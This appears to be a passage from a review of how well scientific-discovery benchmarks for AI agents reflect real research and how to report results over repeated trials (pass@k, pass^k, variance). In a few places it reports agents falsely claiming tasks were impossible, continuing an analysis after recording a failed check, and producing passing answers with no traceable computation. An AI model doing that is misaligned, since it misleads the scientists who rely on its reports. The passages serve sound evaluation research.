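The term "ecological validity" comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it in a narrower sense in the 1940s and 1950s. People use cues, such as how large an object looks, to judge how far away it is. Brunswik called the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates the cue's ecological validity. He used "representative design" for the idea that experimenters should sample situations from their subjects' ordinary surroundings. In one of his studies, an experimenter interrupted a student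 at irregular moments of her day and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The modern meaning of ecological validity is closer to representative design but less strict, since it requires only that tasks resemble real work. Measuring how often an agent would succeed at real work requires a fair sample of that work.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats ecological validity as one aspect of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. For example, benchmark makers might use twenty questions about the 200 fertiliser plots to measure how well agents analyse farm trials.

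- **Content validity** is the degree to which the tasks cover every important aspect of the ability. It is low here, because the questions leave out pests, soil and irrigation.
- Ecological validity is low too if the agents get a tidy file, since real farm records have gaps and mixed units.
- **Predictive validity** is how well scores forecast later performance. The makers could check it by giving several agents next season's trials and seeing whether the top scorers do best.

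Realism does not guarantee that a test measures the right thing, and a test can predict well without it. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), agents reproduce the results of 90 papers from the papers' own code and data. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that trouble configuring the software was by far the most common reason agents failed the benchmark's medium-difficulty tasks. Scientists have the same trouble, so the tasks are realistic, but a low score is then weak evidence about whether an agent can reproduce a finding once the software runs.

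Bean and colleagues also measured how often benchmark makers address such questions. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024, and a keyword search for language-model benchmarks left 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. A group of 29 experts then kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5 per cent used only constructed ones, such as questions about invented conversations. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. In addition, 31.2 per cent compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

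These percentages are approximate. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers language-model benchmarks of every kind and ends before ICLR published DiscoveryBench. Discovery benchmarks are probably more realistic than the average, since their makers often start from real studies.

### The evidence that makers offer

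The most common evidence that a benchmark's tasks are realistic is that they come from published papers. This shows that scientists did the work and that reviewers thought the result worth publishing, but the task may still leave out the hard part. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that papers omit failed attempts and the practical knowledge that researchers rarely write down. An agent that receives a paper's question and its cleaned dataset skips most of the work the researchers had to do.

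Publication doesn't guarantee a correct reference answer. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks built from an established analysis of fruit-fly behaviour. Reviewers checking the tasks found bugs in the scientists' own code that had survived peer review.

A second kind of evidence is an **expert questionnaire**. For ScienceAgentBench, Chen and colleagues asked nine experts, from senior PhD students to professors, to check 106 candidate tasks. The experts judged whether each task was a realistic part of work in their field and whether the instruction described it accurately in professional language. Based on their answers, the team revised 41 instructions and removed three tasks that were not representative enough of real scientific work.

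Chen and colleagues take the small number of removals as a sign that their way of collecting tasks works. The revisions seem just as informative, because more than a third of the instructions needed changes even though the tasks came from real research code.

A questionnaire like this shows that each remaining task looks plausible to someone who does similar work. The experts judged the tasks one by one, so their answers can't show whether the whole set reflects how scientists in the four fields spend their time. The experts also revised the rubrics, but Chen and colleagues don't mention the pass criteria in their summary of the questionnaire. Horstmann and colleagues found one criterion that looks far too loose. In a cell-counting task, a program passes with an average error of 30 cells, but some images contain as few as nine, so a program that answered "zero" for such an image would be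 off by only nine.

**Requests from real users** are better evidence of demand than tasks derived from papers, because each request shows that someone wanted the answer. Bragg and colleagues based many of AstaBench's problems on requests that people had made to research assistants already in use. But users ask for what they think the tool can do, and people who have given up on AI tools, or never tried them, send no requests. The user requests in AstaBench mostly concern finding and summarising literature, while its data-driven discovery tasks come from DiscoveryBench, which derived them from papers.

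*TruthInsightBench* shows that the supplied data contain a result to find. For each task, it re-derives two main results of the source study using only the files that the agent would get. It then repeats each analysis three times, once with a different sample, once with a different method and once with a different definition of the measurement. That makes eight checks per task and 320 for the 40 tasks. The checks rule out impossible tasks, which expert opinion alone can miss. They don't test whether a scientist would meet such a task, and they favour results that survive every reasonable change of method.

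### Which studies become tasks

*DiscoveryBench* reports how much work it takes to turn real studies into tasks. The first step was to find papers that used well-known public datasets and try to repeat their analyses in Python. This took up to 90 person-hours per dataset, and about 30 per cent of the attempts failed.

A further search for more varied studies covered 785 entries with computational notebooks on Zenodo, a public research repository. Over 85 per cent had missing code, code that was hard to translate into Python, or data that weren't open. Fourteen entries became candidates, and three of those passed every check.

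These filters are reasonable, but they change what the benchmark contains. Researchers who publish complete code and open data are probably more careful than average, and fields that work mainly in other programming languages drop out. Other benchmark makers filter tasks in similar ways. Chen and colleagues discarded four tasks because the programs ran too long or were hard to set up, and another because its result varied from run to run. *TruthInsightBench* excludes studies without repeats, controls or some other variation that an agent could use to test a claim. The remaining tasks over-represent clean, reproducible studies with a clear result.

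Few agents are tested on studies that fail to reproduce. CORE-Bench takes its papers from Code Ocean, a site that hosts code in a ready-to-run form. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a clear bias toward projects that already reproduce, and notes that in some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code. Never giving up on a paper's code is a good approach for CORE-Bench, but in one of those fields it would lead an agent to waste much of its time or force the code to produce a meaningless number.

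Some newer benchmarks include studies that reproduce or replicate poorly. On REPRO-Bench, an agent rates the reproducibility of social science papers, which ranges from weak to strong, on a scale from 1 to 4. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) has 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences, including some that did not replicate, with 3,128 checkpoints for partial credit. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, the agent must also commit to an analysis plan before it starts the analysis, as careful human replicators do.

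### What the makers leave out

Most benchmarks give the agent a tidy dataset, so they start after much of the research is over. Before an agronomist has a tidy file on 200 plots, for example, somebody has to choose to study fertiliser instead of drainage, persuade farmers to share their records and notice that one harvester's sensor reads 10 per cent too high.

Benchmark makers nearly always choose the research question. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) finds that the few existing benchmarks in social science test almost exclusively whether agents can re-run an analysis, not how they turn a question into a research design. Bisht and colleagues note that in prominent successes of AI scientists, such as a proposed drug for an eye disease, people still chose the problem, supplied the data and defined success. A benchmark that sets all three in advance is a fairly realistic test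 of an assistant, but it can't support claims about an autonomous scientist.

Most benchmarks also give the agent the data. *ReplicatorBench* is an exception, requiring agents to find new data to test the claim. Even fewer benchmarks require agents to judge the quality of data. GeneBench does, but its makers planted the faults in simulated files and left evidence of each one.

The size of a task's programs and data is easier to measure than other aspects of its realism. Horstmann and colleagues count an average of 41 lines per program in ScienceAgentBench (Chen and colleagues, who created the benchmark, report 59). The programs behind Horstmann and colleagues' fly tasks average 447 lines, and DiscoveryBench analyses average 24. ScienceAgentBench datasets average 54 megabytes, and the fly data are more than 250 times larger.

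With large files, an agent has to estimate how long a program will run and decide when to stop it. The agents in the fly study were bad at this. In four cases, an agent mistook the total time used by all the processor's cores for elapsed time, concluded that a script had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had, and stopped it too early. A test with a 54-megabyte file is unlikely to reveal this weakness.

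### A whole analysis from a fly laboratory

Horstmann and colleagues, from Cornell University and the Janelia Research Campus, studied what happens when an agent has to join the stages of an analysis. Their pipeline starts with videos of fruit flies in which light turns chosen nerve cells on or off. It ends with a statistical test that compares ten genetic lines with a control group to see whether this changes how long the flies' legs stay on the ground.

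They based the pass criteria on what would persuade a scientist to use the agent's solution in place of their own. Where they had correct labels, an agent passed if

score(agent) ≥ (1 − ε) × score(scientist)

where ε is a small tolerance set with domain scientists. If the scientist's program were right 95 per cent of the time and ε were 0.02, the agent would need 93.1 per cent. For stages without labels, every output had to be within a tolerance of the scientist's.

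Four set-ups, using Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, attempted each stage separately three times. Two of them, Claude Code with Opus and Codex with GPT-5.4, also attempted the whole pipeline three times each, with full instructions for every stage. The last column shows the number of strict passes in those six runs.

| Stage | Time a scientist needs | On its own | In the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
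| Track each fly's body | Days to months | No set-up passed | 0 of 6 |
| Put the paths on a common scale | Hours to days | Three set-ups mostly passed | 1 of 6 |
| Locate 21 points on each fly | Days to months | Three set-ups mostly passed | 1 of 6 |
| Compute features of movement | Hours to days | Nearly all trials passed | 1 of 6, given correct tracking |
| Detect walking | Days to months | Nearly all trials passed | 3 of 6 |
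| Separate steps into swing and stance | Days | One set-up passed, twice | 0 of 6, given correct tracking |
| Compare the genetic lines | Hours | Both Opus set-ups solved it | 0 of 6 |

Errors that accumulate across stages explain only part of the drop. Horstmann and colleagues graded the common scale, the 21 points and the walking detector separately from the earlier stages, and the agents still did worse on them. The agents also worked less thoroughly in the long task. Claude Code trained its point-locating models for less time, and Codex left out a training technique that it had used in all of its single-stage trials. Nearly half of the model files that agents submitted for locating points and detecting walking broke the required format, so the graders couldn't run them.

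To find where the final comparison went wrong, the researchers replaced parts of the agents' work with correct results. With only the body tracking corrected, the final stage still failed every time. With correct inputs from all the earlier stages, Claude Code passed in two of three trials and Codex in one. The earlier stages seem to account for the whole drop for Codex, but Claude Code's final analysis had also got worse.

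In six more runs, the agents received only the raw data and the scientific goal. These runs also failed, but no worse than the runs with full instructions. The agents therefore struggled mainly with carrying out the stages within a long task, and less with working out what the stages should be.

The study also shows that a benchmark that gives agents a score can hide how poorly they judge their own work. When agents located points on the flies, they had labelled examples and a clear measure of error. Results improved from the first version to the last in every trial with more than one version, and in nine of eleven trials the agents submitted their best version. For body tracking, the agents had no labels and had to judge their own work. In six of eight trials they submitted something worse than an earlier version, and in four they submitted something worse than their first. The agents looked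 at images of their results, as a scientist would, but often misread them. In one submission, all the correct detections were visibly offset from the flies.

This is one pipeline in one field. Stronger models have since replaced the two tested, so the end-to-end failures may already be out of date. The gap between tasks with a supplied measure of success and tasks without one seems more likely to last, because such a measure makes it much easier to train and test an agent.

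Even this study leaves out the first steps of research. The scientists chose the question, bred the flies and recorded the videos.

### Do scores carry over to other work?

If scores predict performance elsewhere, two benchmarks of the same ability should roughly agree. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) describes two that seem not to. According to the paper, CORE-Bench Hard shows AI systems reproducing scientific research, while ReplicationBench finds poor performance "on the same scientific task". The paper calls these results directly conflicting.

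Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish reproducing a paper's results with the original code from re-implementing the analysis without it. CORE-Bench Hard tests reproduction. The agent has to get a paper's existing code running and read the answers from the output. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests re-implementation. The agent gets the text of an astrophysics paper and its data, but no code, and must write the analysis itself. One of the easiest of its 111 tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, which takes an expert a few minutes. One of the hardest is to build a program that computes gravitational forces by the paper's method and to measure its error, which would take an expert weeks.

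The best-known scores were also measured at different times and with different scaffolds. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists CORE-Bench Hard results, all obtained with the CORE-Agent scaffold, for several models that Ye and colleagues tested.

| Model (2025 tests) | CORE-Bench Hard | ReplicationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9%, or 33.3% at high effort | 19% |
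| GPT-5 | 26.7% | 18% |
| o3 | 24.4% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% at low effort, 26.7% at high | 14% |

With these set-ups, models scored less than twice as high on CORE-Bench Hard as on ReplicationBench, and they ranked in nearly the same order on both. The differences between neighbouring models are too small for the ranking to be strong evidence, but nothing in the table looks contradictory.

Agents achieved the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench using newer scaffolds. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found 15 errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts in CORE-Bench Hard, and introduced a corrected version with 39 tasks. GPT-5 scored 84.6 per cent on this version with the Codex scaffold, compared with 26.7 per cent on the original with CORE-Agent. The corrections may explain some of the rise, but on the same corrected tasks GPT-5.4 scored 51.3 per cent with CORE-Agent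 and 94.9 per cent with Codex.

A better scaffold would probably raise scores on ReplicationBench too. Ye and colleagues allowed six hours per run, but o3's median run lasted five minutes, and agents often gave up after wrongly claiming that a task was impossible. The scaffold also affects how realistic a test is. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), which lists ecological validity among its design principles, points out that many researchers simply use general-purpose coding agents.

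Some of the gap between the two kinds of task is real, though. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading agent set-ups in late 2026 on 93 tasks that require turning a paper's claims into a working analysis. The best set-up earned 59.1 per cent of the partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks. There were 71 tasks that no set-up fully reproduced. The agents were weakest at checking the results.

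Success on CORE-Bench carries over to new fields when the kind of task stays the same. Nadgir and colleagues wrote 19 similar tasks, mostly in engineering and physics, fields that CORE-Bench hardly covers. Twelve Codex set-ups scored between 84.2 and 100 per cent on them. Removing the original code seems to matter much more than changing the field.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment closer to actual research, in which people reproduced results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, with or without an agent. Those with an agent took about half as long. The true speed-up is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the person finished. This is good evidence that agents can help with the kind of work CORE-Bench represents, but testing the benchmark's predictive validity would require comparing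 several agents with different scores to see whether people gain more from the higher-scoring ones.

### What realism costs

Tasks from real papers carry a risk of contamination. To measure this, Ye and colleagues made agents guess the answers without running code, and the guesses were right less than 9 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues also masked the key results in each paper. Without the masks, some agents scored at least 15 to 20 percentage points higher because they copied the numbers. Masking makes the task less realistic, since a scientist who replicates a paper can see its results, but an unmasked test would partly measure copying.

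Some benchmarks simulate worlds with altered laws so that models can't rely on remembered findings, but this makes the tasks less realistic. *TruthInsightBench* uses real data and hides the source study, though it acknowledges that a model may have seen the study in training.

Realism also conflicts with having a checkable answer. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that research benchmarks have a reference to grade against only because a human has already done the work. Open-ended research has no such reference. If the agent also picks its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. An AI reviewer may miss either problem, since a paper can read well even if the agent never ran the experiments as described.

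Horstmann and colleagues faced a smaller version of this choice when they wrote their instructions. Agents that weren't told the pass criterion tended to produce work too poor for the next stage, so the researchers added explicit measures and targets. As a result, the agents didn't have to work out what "good enough" means, which is often part of a scientist's job.

Chen and colleagues defend narrow tasks by arguing that an agent can't automate a whole study if it fails at the individual steps. They want careful tests of single tasks before anyone claims end-to-end automation. Narrow tasks also make failures easier to locate, and they are useful to automate, since an agent can usually draft a program for a ScienceAgentBench task in under ten minutes, while a person needs hours. Horstmann and colleagues add that scientists already build on trusted modules, and that a laboratory may want an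 agent to write just one, such as the walking detector. For that laboratory, a single-stage test with a strict criterion is more realistic than a test of the whole pipeline.

An agent that fails a stage will probably fail any pipeline that needs it, but passing the stages separately does not reliably predict success on the whole pipeline. The fly agents passed several stages separately, then did worse on them when they were combined. Benchmark makers who want to draw conclusions about whole studies therefore need at least a few tasks that join the stages. Replacing an agent's intermediate results with correct ones, as Horstmann and colleagues did, recovers much of the diagnostic value of narrow tasks, but someone must first produce a correct result for every stage.

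## What success rates over repeated trials show and hide

In the fly study, Claude Code passed the final statistical comparison in two of three trials when given correct inputs. Repeated trials differ because a language model generates text partly at random, and an early difference can change the rest of the analysis.

### Four ways to count successes

The single-trial success rate is the share of tasks that an agent passes when it attempts each task once. The mean success rate is the average of this rate over several runs through the whole set. For k trials at the same task, pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. When k is 1, both equal the single-trial success rate.

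If an agent has probability p of solving a task and its trials are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Nobody knows p, so evaluators run n trials, count the successes c, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The first formula subtracts from 1 the share of possible groups that contain only failures, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. Suppose an agent solves a task in three of five trials. Those five trials form ten pairs. One pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 0.9, and three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. The evaluator then averages these estimates over all tasks.

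Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit the first estimator to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) and the second to *τ-bench* (2024). They also warn against estimating pass^k by raising the observed success rate to the power k. In the example, this gives 0.6², or 0.36, instead of 0.3. On average, this method overstates pass^k because it can count the same successful trial more than once.

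Two agents with the same mean success rate can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the other half, while agent B has an even chance of solving each task on every attempt. On any given task, agent B has about a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵) of failing five times in a row, and the same chance of succeeding five times in a row.

| Over five trials | Agent A | Agent B |
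|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 50% | 97% |
| pass^5 | 50% | 3% |

Someone who knows which tasks suit Agent A can assign it those tasks and do the rest another way. Agent B's work needs checking every time, but it can solve almost any task within a few attempts. The mean alone doesn't distinguish the two agents, so readers need the number of successes on each task.

### Too few tasks or too few trials

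A measured success rate is uncertain for two reasons. The benchmark contains only some of the tasks it might have contained, and the agent might have done better or worse on another day. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two:

variance of the mean success rate = (τ² + w/N) / M

M is the number of tasks, and N is the number of trials per task. τ² is the variance across tasks of the agent's true success probability p, so it is large if the agent almost always succeeds at some tasks and almost always fails at others. w is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks, which is largest when p is close to 1/2 on every task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding trials per task shrinks only the second.

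With one trial per task, τ² + w equals m(1 − m), where m is the mean success rate. A score of 30 per cent on 26 tasks therefore has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 26), or 9 percentage points, and a 95 per cent interval of about 12 to 48 per cent. EurekaBench has 26 problems, and its best agents score just under 30 per cent. Its scores are graded, which usually makes the interval narrower, but small differences between its leading agents are still weak evidence that one is better than another.

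Running each of the 26 tasks five times might narrow the confidence interval a great deal or not at all. If the agent has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task, the interval shrinks from plus or minus 18 points to plus or minus 8. If it always solves the same 30 per cent of tasks, the interval stays at 18 points, because the extra trials repeat the first result. Here the interval reflects uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, since its score on these 26 is exact.

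A common mistake is to count every trial as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeded in 48 per cent of the 400 trials. The correct standard error is 7.3 percentage points, but treating all 400 results as independent gives only 2.5.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from some larger collection. DiscoveryBench badly violates this assumption because it takes many tasks from a single paper, and repeating the tasks more times cannot correct for that.

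When two agents attempt the same tasks, the difference between their success rates can be estimated more precisely than either rate alone. On 104 travel-booking tasks, Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training. Each version's success rate had a standard error of more than three points, but the 9.3-point difference between them had a standard error of only 1.1 points.

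### How much repeated runs differ

One large study of repeated runs comes from software engineering. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which agents fix reported problems in real programs. The study tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word. It ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 trials in all.

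The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The spread was no smaller at a temperature of zero, which in theory removes the randomness. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still change the occasional word. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same text for 93 tokens (fragments of words), then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

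A standard formula gives the number of runs that each of two agents needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference d at the 5 per cent significance level:

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / d)²

σ is the standard deviation between runs, and its median in this study was 1.5 points. Detecting a two-point improvement then takes 9 runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. A ten-point improvement may show up in a single run.

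Discovery benchmarks have fewer tasks, so their scores should vary more from run to run. If ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks were as unpredictable as these 500, the standard deviation of its score across runs would be 1.5 × √(500/102), or 3.3 points. On the HAL leaderboard, o3 leads GPT-5 by 2.9 points with one run each. Confirming a true difference of that size would take about 20 runs of each model.

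Real agents fall between Agents A and B. With its better scaffold, a coding model called DeepSWE-preview had a mean success rate of 34.4 per cent, a pass@5 of 52.9 and a pass^5 of 15.5. If its chance of success were the same on every task, pass@5 would be 88 per cent and pass^5 below 1 per cent. The actual figures are much closer together, so its chance of success must be near 100 per cent on some tasks and near zero on others. Even so, it solved more than three times as many tasks at least once in five trials as it solved in all five.

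In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had five agents attempt each of 50 tasks five times. The tasks came from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in eleven fields that sorts scores into pass, partial credit and fail. Between trials, 18 per cent of the tasks moved from one of these bands to another for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 46 per cent did for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

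In a larger round of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Only 25.3 per cent of the tasks changed band. The 50 tasks came from these 87, so at that rate about 13 of them would have been unstable, but Sediqin and colleagues found 23. Five trials are evidently too few to measure instability precisely.

In this round, the measured variance in scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between trials at the same task. Putting these values into Milletarì and Kundu's formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points for one trial at each of the 87 tasks. Running five trials at each task would lower it only to 4.2, at five times the cost. Doubling the number of tasks would lower it to 3.2 at twice the cost of running the agent, although someone would have to write the new tasks.

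Sediqin and colleagues also found a bias in individual successes. On tasks that an agent had passed in its original run but where its repeats gave mixed results, the repeats scored on average between 0.12 and 0.31 lower than the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over all tasks, the average change was close to zero. Selecting the tasks that an agent passed also selects the trials in which it was lucky, and any showcase of an agent's best discoveries will have the same bias.

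### Reliability in multi-stage analysis

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatability on work closer to data-driven discovery. Its 97 tasks are simulated industrial quality-control projects. The agent requests data in batches, runs a series of statistical analyses and writes a report. Some of the analyses are checks whose results determine whether the agent should continue, change course or stop. To succeed, it has to follow the correct route from start to finish.

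Thirteen models made three attempts at each task. The share of tasks solved at least once (pass@3) ranged from 23 to 37 per cent across models, and the share solved all three times (pass^3) ranged from 10 to 29 per cent. The agents were least reliable on the 18 tasks that required a change of course. Only two of the thirteen models solved any of these tasks all three times, and the best result was two tasks.

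The 97 tasks are variations on 15 industrial cases, so an agent that misunderstands one case will probably fail several tasks. Peng and colleagues therefore resample whole cases rather than single tasks to calculate their intervals. More benchmarks built from a few source studies should use this method.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox and reports much larger gaps. The 507 tasks are business workflows, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim while talking to a simulated customer. Over 20 trials, Claude Opus 5 had a mean success rate of 66.5 per cent and solved 47.5 per cent of the tasks every time (pass^20). Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, solved 89.4 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 10.9 per cent every time.

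These figures can't be used as a measure of reliability in scientific analysis, because the agent has to get facts from a customer whose replies may vary, and a single wrong change to a database fails the trial. Part of the difference between Thinkingbox and DMAIC-Bench also comes from the choice of k, the number of trials. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of passing each trial of every task has a pass^3 of 86 per cent and a pass^20 of 36 per cent.

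### How discovery benchmarks report their trials

ScienceAgentBench bases its success rate on the best of three runs per task, so the rate is a pass@3. Chen and colleagues chose the best run first by whether the program met the pass criterion, then by whether it ran, then by its similarity to the reference program, and finally by cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 32.4 per cent is therefore the share of tasks that it solved at least once. Judging from this figure alone, its mean success rate could be anywhere from 10.8 per cent, if it solved each of those tasks only once in three runs, to 32.4 per cent, if it solved them every time. The paper gives the means in an appendix.

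The reported cost also covers only the selected runs. It averages 5.7 cents per task, but obtaining those runs took three runs per task. A laboratory that wanted the reported success rate would pay about three times as much and would also need the answer key to choose among the programs.

The HAL leaderboard for Chen and colleagues' tasks defines an agent's "confidence interval" as the range from its lowest to its highest score over repeated runs. All 19 entries list a single run, so none has an interval. Even with repeated runs, the range would be misleading. With two runs, the agent's typical score lies outside the range about half the time, and further runs can only widen it, whereas they narrow a true confidence interval. The range also doesn't reflect the uncertainty from having only 102 tasks.

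*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) reports results more thoroughly. In each of its 20 tasks, an agent builds a machine-learning model, whose performance is compared with the best published result. Fourteen agents attempted each task at least ten times. The paper averages scores over all these runs, counts failed ones as zero and gives 95 per cent intervals.

Lupidi and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that agents "exceed human SOTA in four tasks", where SOTA means the state of the art. Exceeding it on a task requires only one winning run. With fourteen agents and at least ten runs each, the claim rests on the best of at least 140 tries at each task. They report that 1.58 per cent of results beat the published record. The four successes show that these agents can sometimes find a better model, but they are little guide to what one run will produce.

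| Test | Trials per task | What the main score counts |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, Chen and colleagues | 3 | Tasks solved in the best trial |
| ScienceAgentBench on HAL | 1 | Tasks solved |
| TruthInsightBench | 1 | Average of graded scores |
| BioMysteryBench, Vals AI | 3 | Average success rate |
| Autonomous Science Bench, Wen and Liu | 3 | Share of all trials that pass |
| DiscoverPhysics, Wiemann and colleagues | 5 | Share of attempts that pass; also worlds passed at least once |
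| AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues | At least 10 | Average of graded scores, with failures as zero |
| DMAIC-Bench, Peng and colleagues | 3 | Average of graded scores; also pass@3 and pass^3 |

Reporting both a mean success rate and pass@k reveals more than either alone. In DiscoverPhysics, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4 per cent of its attempts and solved 11 of the 22 worlds at least once, so its success rate on those 11 was about 53 per cent. GPT-5.5 solved only 8 worlds (36.4 per cent) at least once, but succeeded in about 60 per cent of its attempts at them. Claude's higher overall success rate therefore comes from solving more worlds, not from solving them more reliably.

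The two averages still leave pass^5 very uncertain. With about 29 successes, Claude could have passed between zero and four worlds every time, so its pass^5 could be anywhere from 0 to 18 per cent. A single column listing the number of successes in each world would give the exact figure.

### Retries without an answer key

An evaluator calculating pass@k can use the reference answer to see which of the k trials succeeded. A scientist who runs an agent five times on a new dataset has no reference answer and must choose among five reports whose conclusions may all differ. If she picks one at random, her chance of being right is the mean success rate, however high pass@5 may be. Some DiscoveryBench agents received score feedback between attempts, which she would not have.

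In practice she would check the reports, but her checks are fallible. Suppose she accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, then chooses at random among the answers she accepted. The table shows the results of five independent trials on a moderately hard problem, which the agent solves 30 per cent of the time, and on a very hard one, which it solves 5 per cent of the time.

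| | 30% problem | 5% problem |
|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 83% | 23% |
| She adopts a correct answer | 61% | 14% |
| She adopts a wrong answer | 32% | 60% |
| She accepts none of the five | 7% | 26% |

Compared with a single unchecked trial, retrying doubles her chance of a correct answer on the moderately hard problem and nearly triples it on the very hard one. But on the very hard problem, she is still four times as likely to end up with a wrong answer as a right one. Like a laboratory screening mostly false ideas, she most needs a check that rarely accepts a wrong answer.

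Some fields have such a check. A proof assistant is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If an agent produces 99 broken proofs and one valid one, the program identifies the valid one with little effort, so the failures do no harm. For this kind of work, pass@k is the right measure and pass^k is nearly irrelevant, since a theorem needs to be proved only once. A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

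Findings from data can seldom be checked as cheaply as a proof. If an agent suggests a catalyst, a laboratory can test it, and the test may be almost as conclusive as a proof check, but each wrong suggestion costs money. Suppose a trial costs $1, a laboratory test costs $1,000 and one suggestion in ten is right. The average cost of a success is then (1 + 1,000)/0.1, or about $10,000, nearly all of it for testing. A higher success rate per trial would save far more than cheaper trials. For some findings, such as a claim about the causes of a pattern in old survey data, there may be no decisive test.

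Developers can also use pass@k without a check outside the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that a model can produce but doesn't produce consistently, which further training might make more common. They found that training raised Qwen3.8-27B's mean success rate on the Thinkingbox tasks in all five business areas, but the change in the share of tasks it solved at least once in five or twenty trials was too small to distinguish from chance. The training seems mostly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time. Milletarì and Kundu caution that pass@k doesn't predict what a model can do after training or set an upper limit on it.

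### Making the same mistake every time

When a scientist can't check an agent's answer directly, she may have the agent repeat the analysis and see whether it gets the same result. This works if the agent's errors vary between trials. If 40 per cent of trials give the right answer and the rest give many different wrong ones, the most common answer is probably right. But if the other 60 per cent all give the same wrong answer, the most common answer is wrong, and repetition makes it look more trustworthy.

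pass^k can't distinguish these cases. An agent that succeeds in two of three trials has a pass^3 of zero on that task, as does an agent that makes the same error three times. The mean success rate separates those two agents, but it gives the same score to an agent with one persistent misconception as to one with a different slip in each trial.

DMAIC-Bench shows that persistent errors are common in statistical work. Peng and colleagues made versions of the same project in which a check passes with one set of data and fails with another. Agents took the correct next step 92 per cent of the time when the check passed, but only 19 per cent of the time when it failed. Most of the mistakes after a failed check came from carrying on as if it had passed. An agent that always continued, whatever the data showed, would produce much the same pattern.

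In one task, inspectors judge circuit boards by eye, and the agent must first check whether they agree well enough with an answer key for their judgements to be usable. Kappa, the measure of agreement, must be at least 0.60. GPT-6 Astra calculated 0.55 and wrote that the inspection criteria had not been validated. The project should have ended there, but the model went on to analyse the inspectors' reject rates. Across all the models, Peng and colleagues counted 174 errors in which the agent correctly calculated and recorded a failed check, then ran the analysis that the check ruled out.

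Stable results can also hide a poor method. Sediqin and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest tasks that changed band, but they found no traceable computation behind the answer in 10 of its 21 recorded passes. An agent that recalls a published value or makes a plausible guess may give the same answer in every trial.

Conversely, an agent that alternates between two valid analyses with opposite conclusions will have a low pass^k even though it has made no mistake. Benchmark makers could identify all these cases by recording the agent's conclusion in each trial as well as whether it passed. This would help them choose a remedy, because an agent that repeats one wrong answer needs a different one from an agent that gives several wrong answers or alternates between two defensible ones.

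### What a pass mark leaves out

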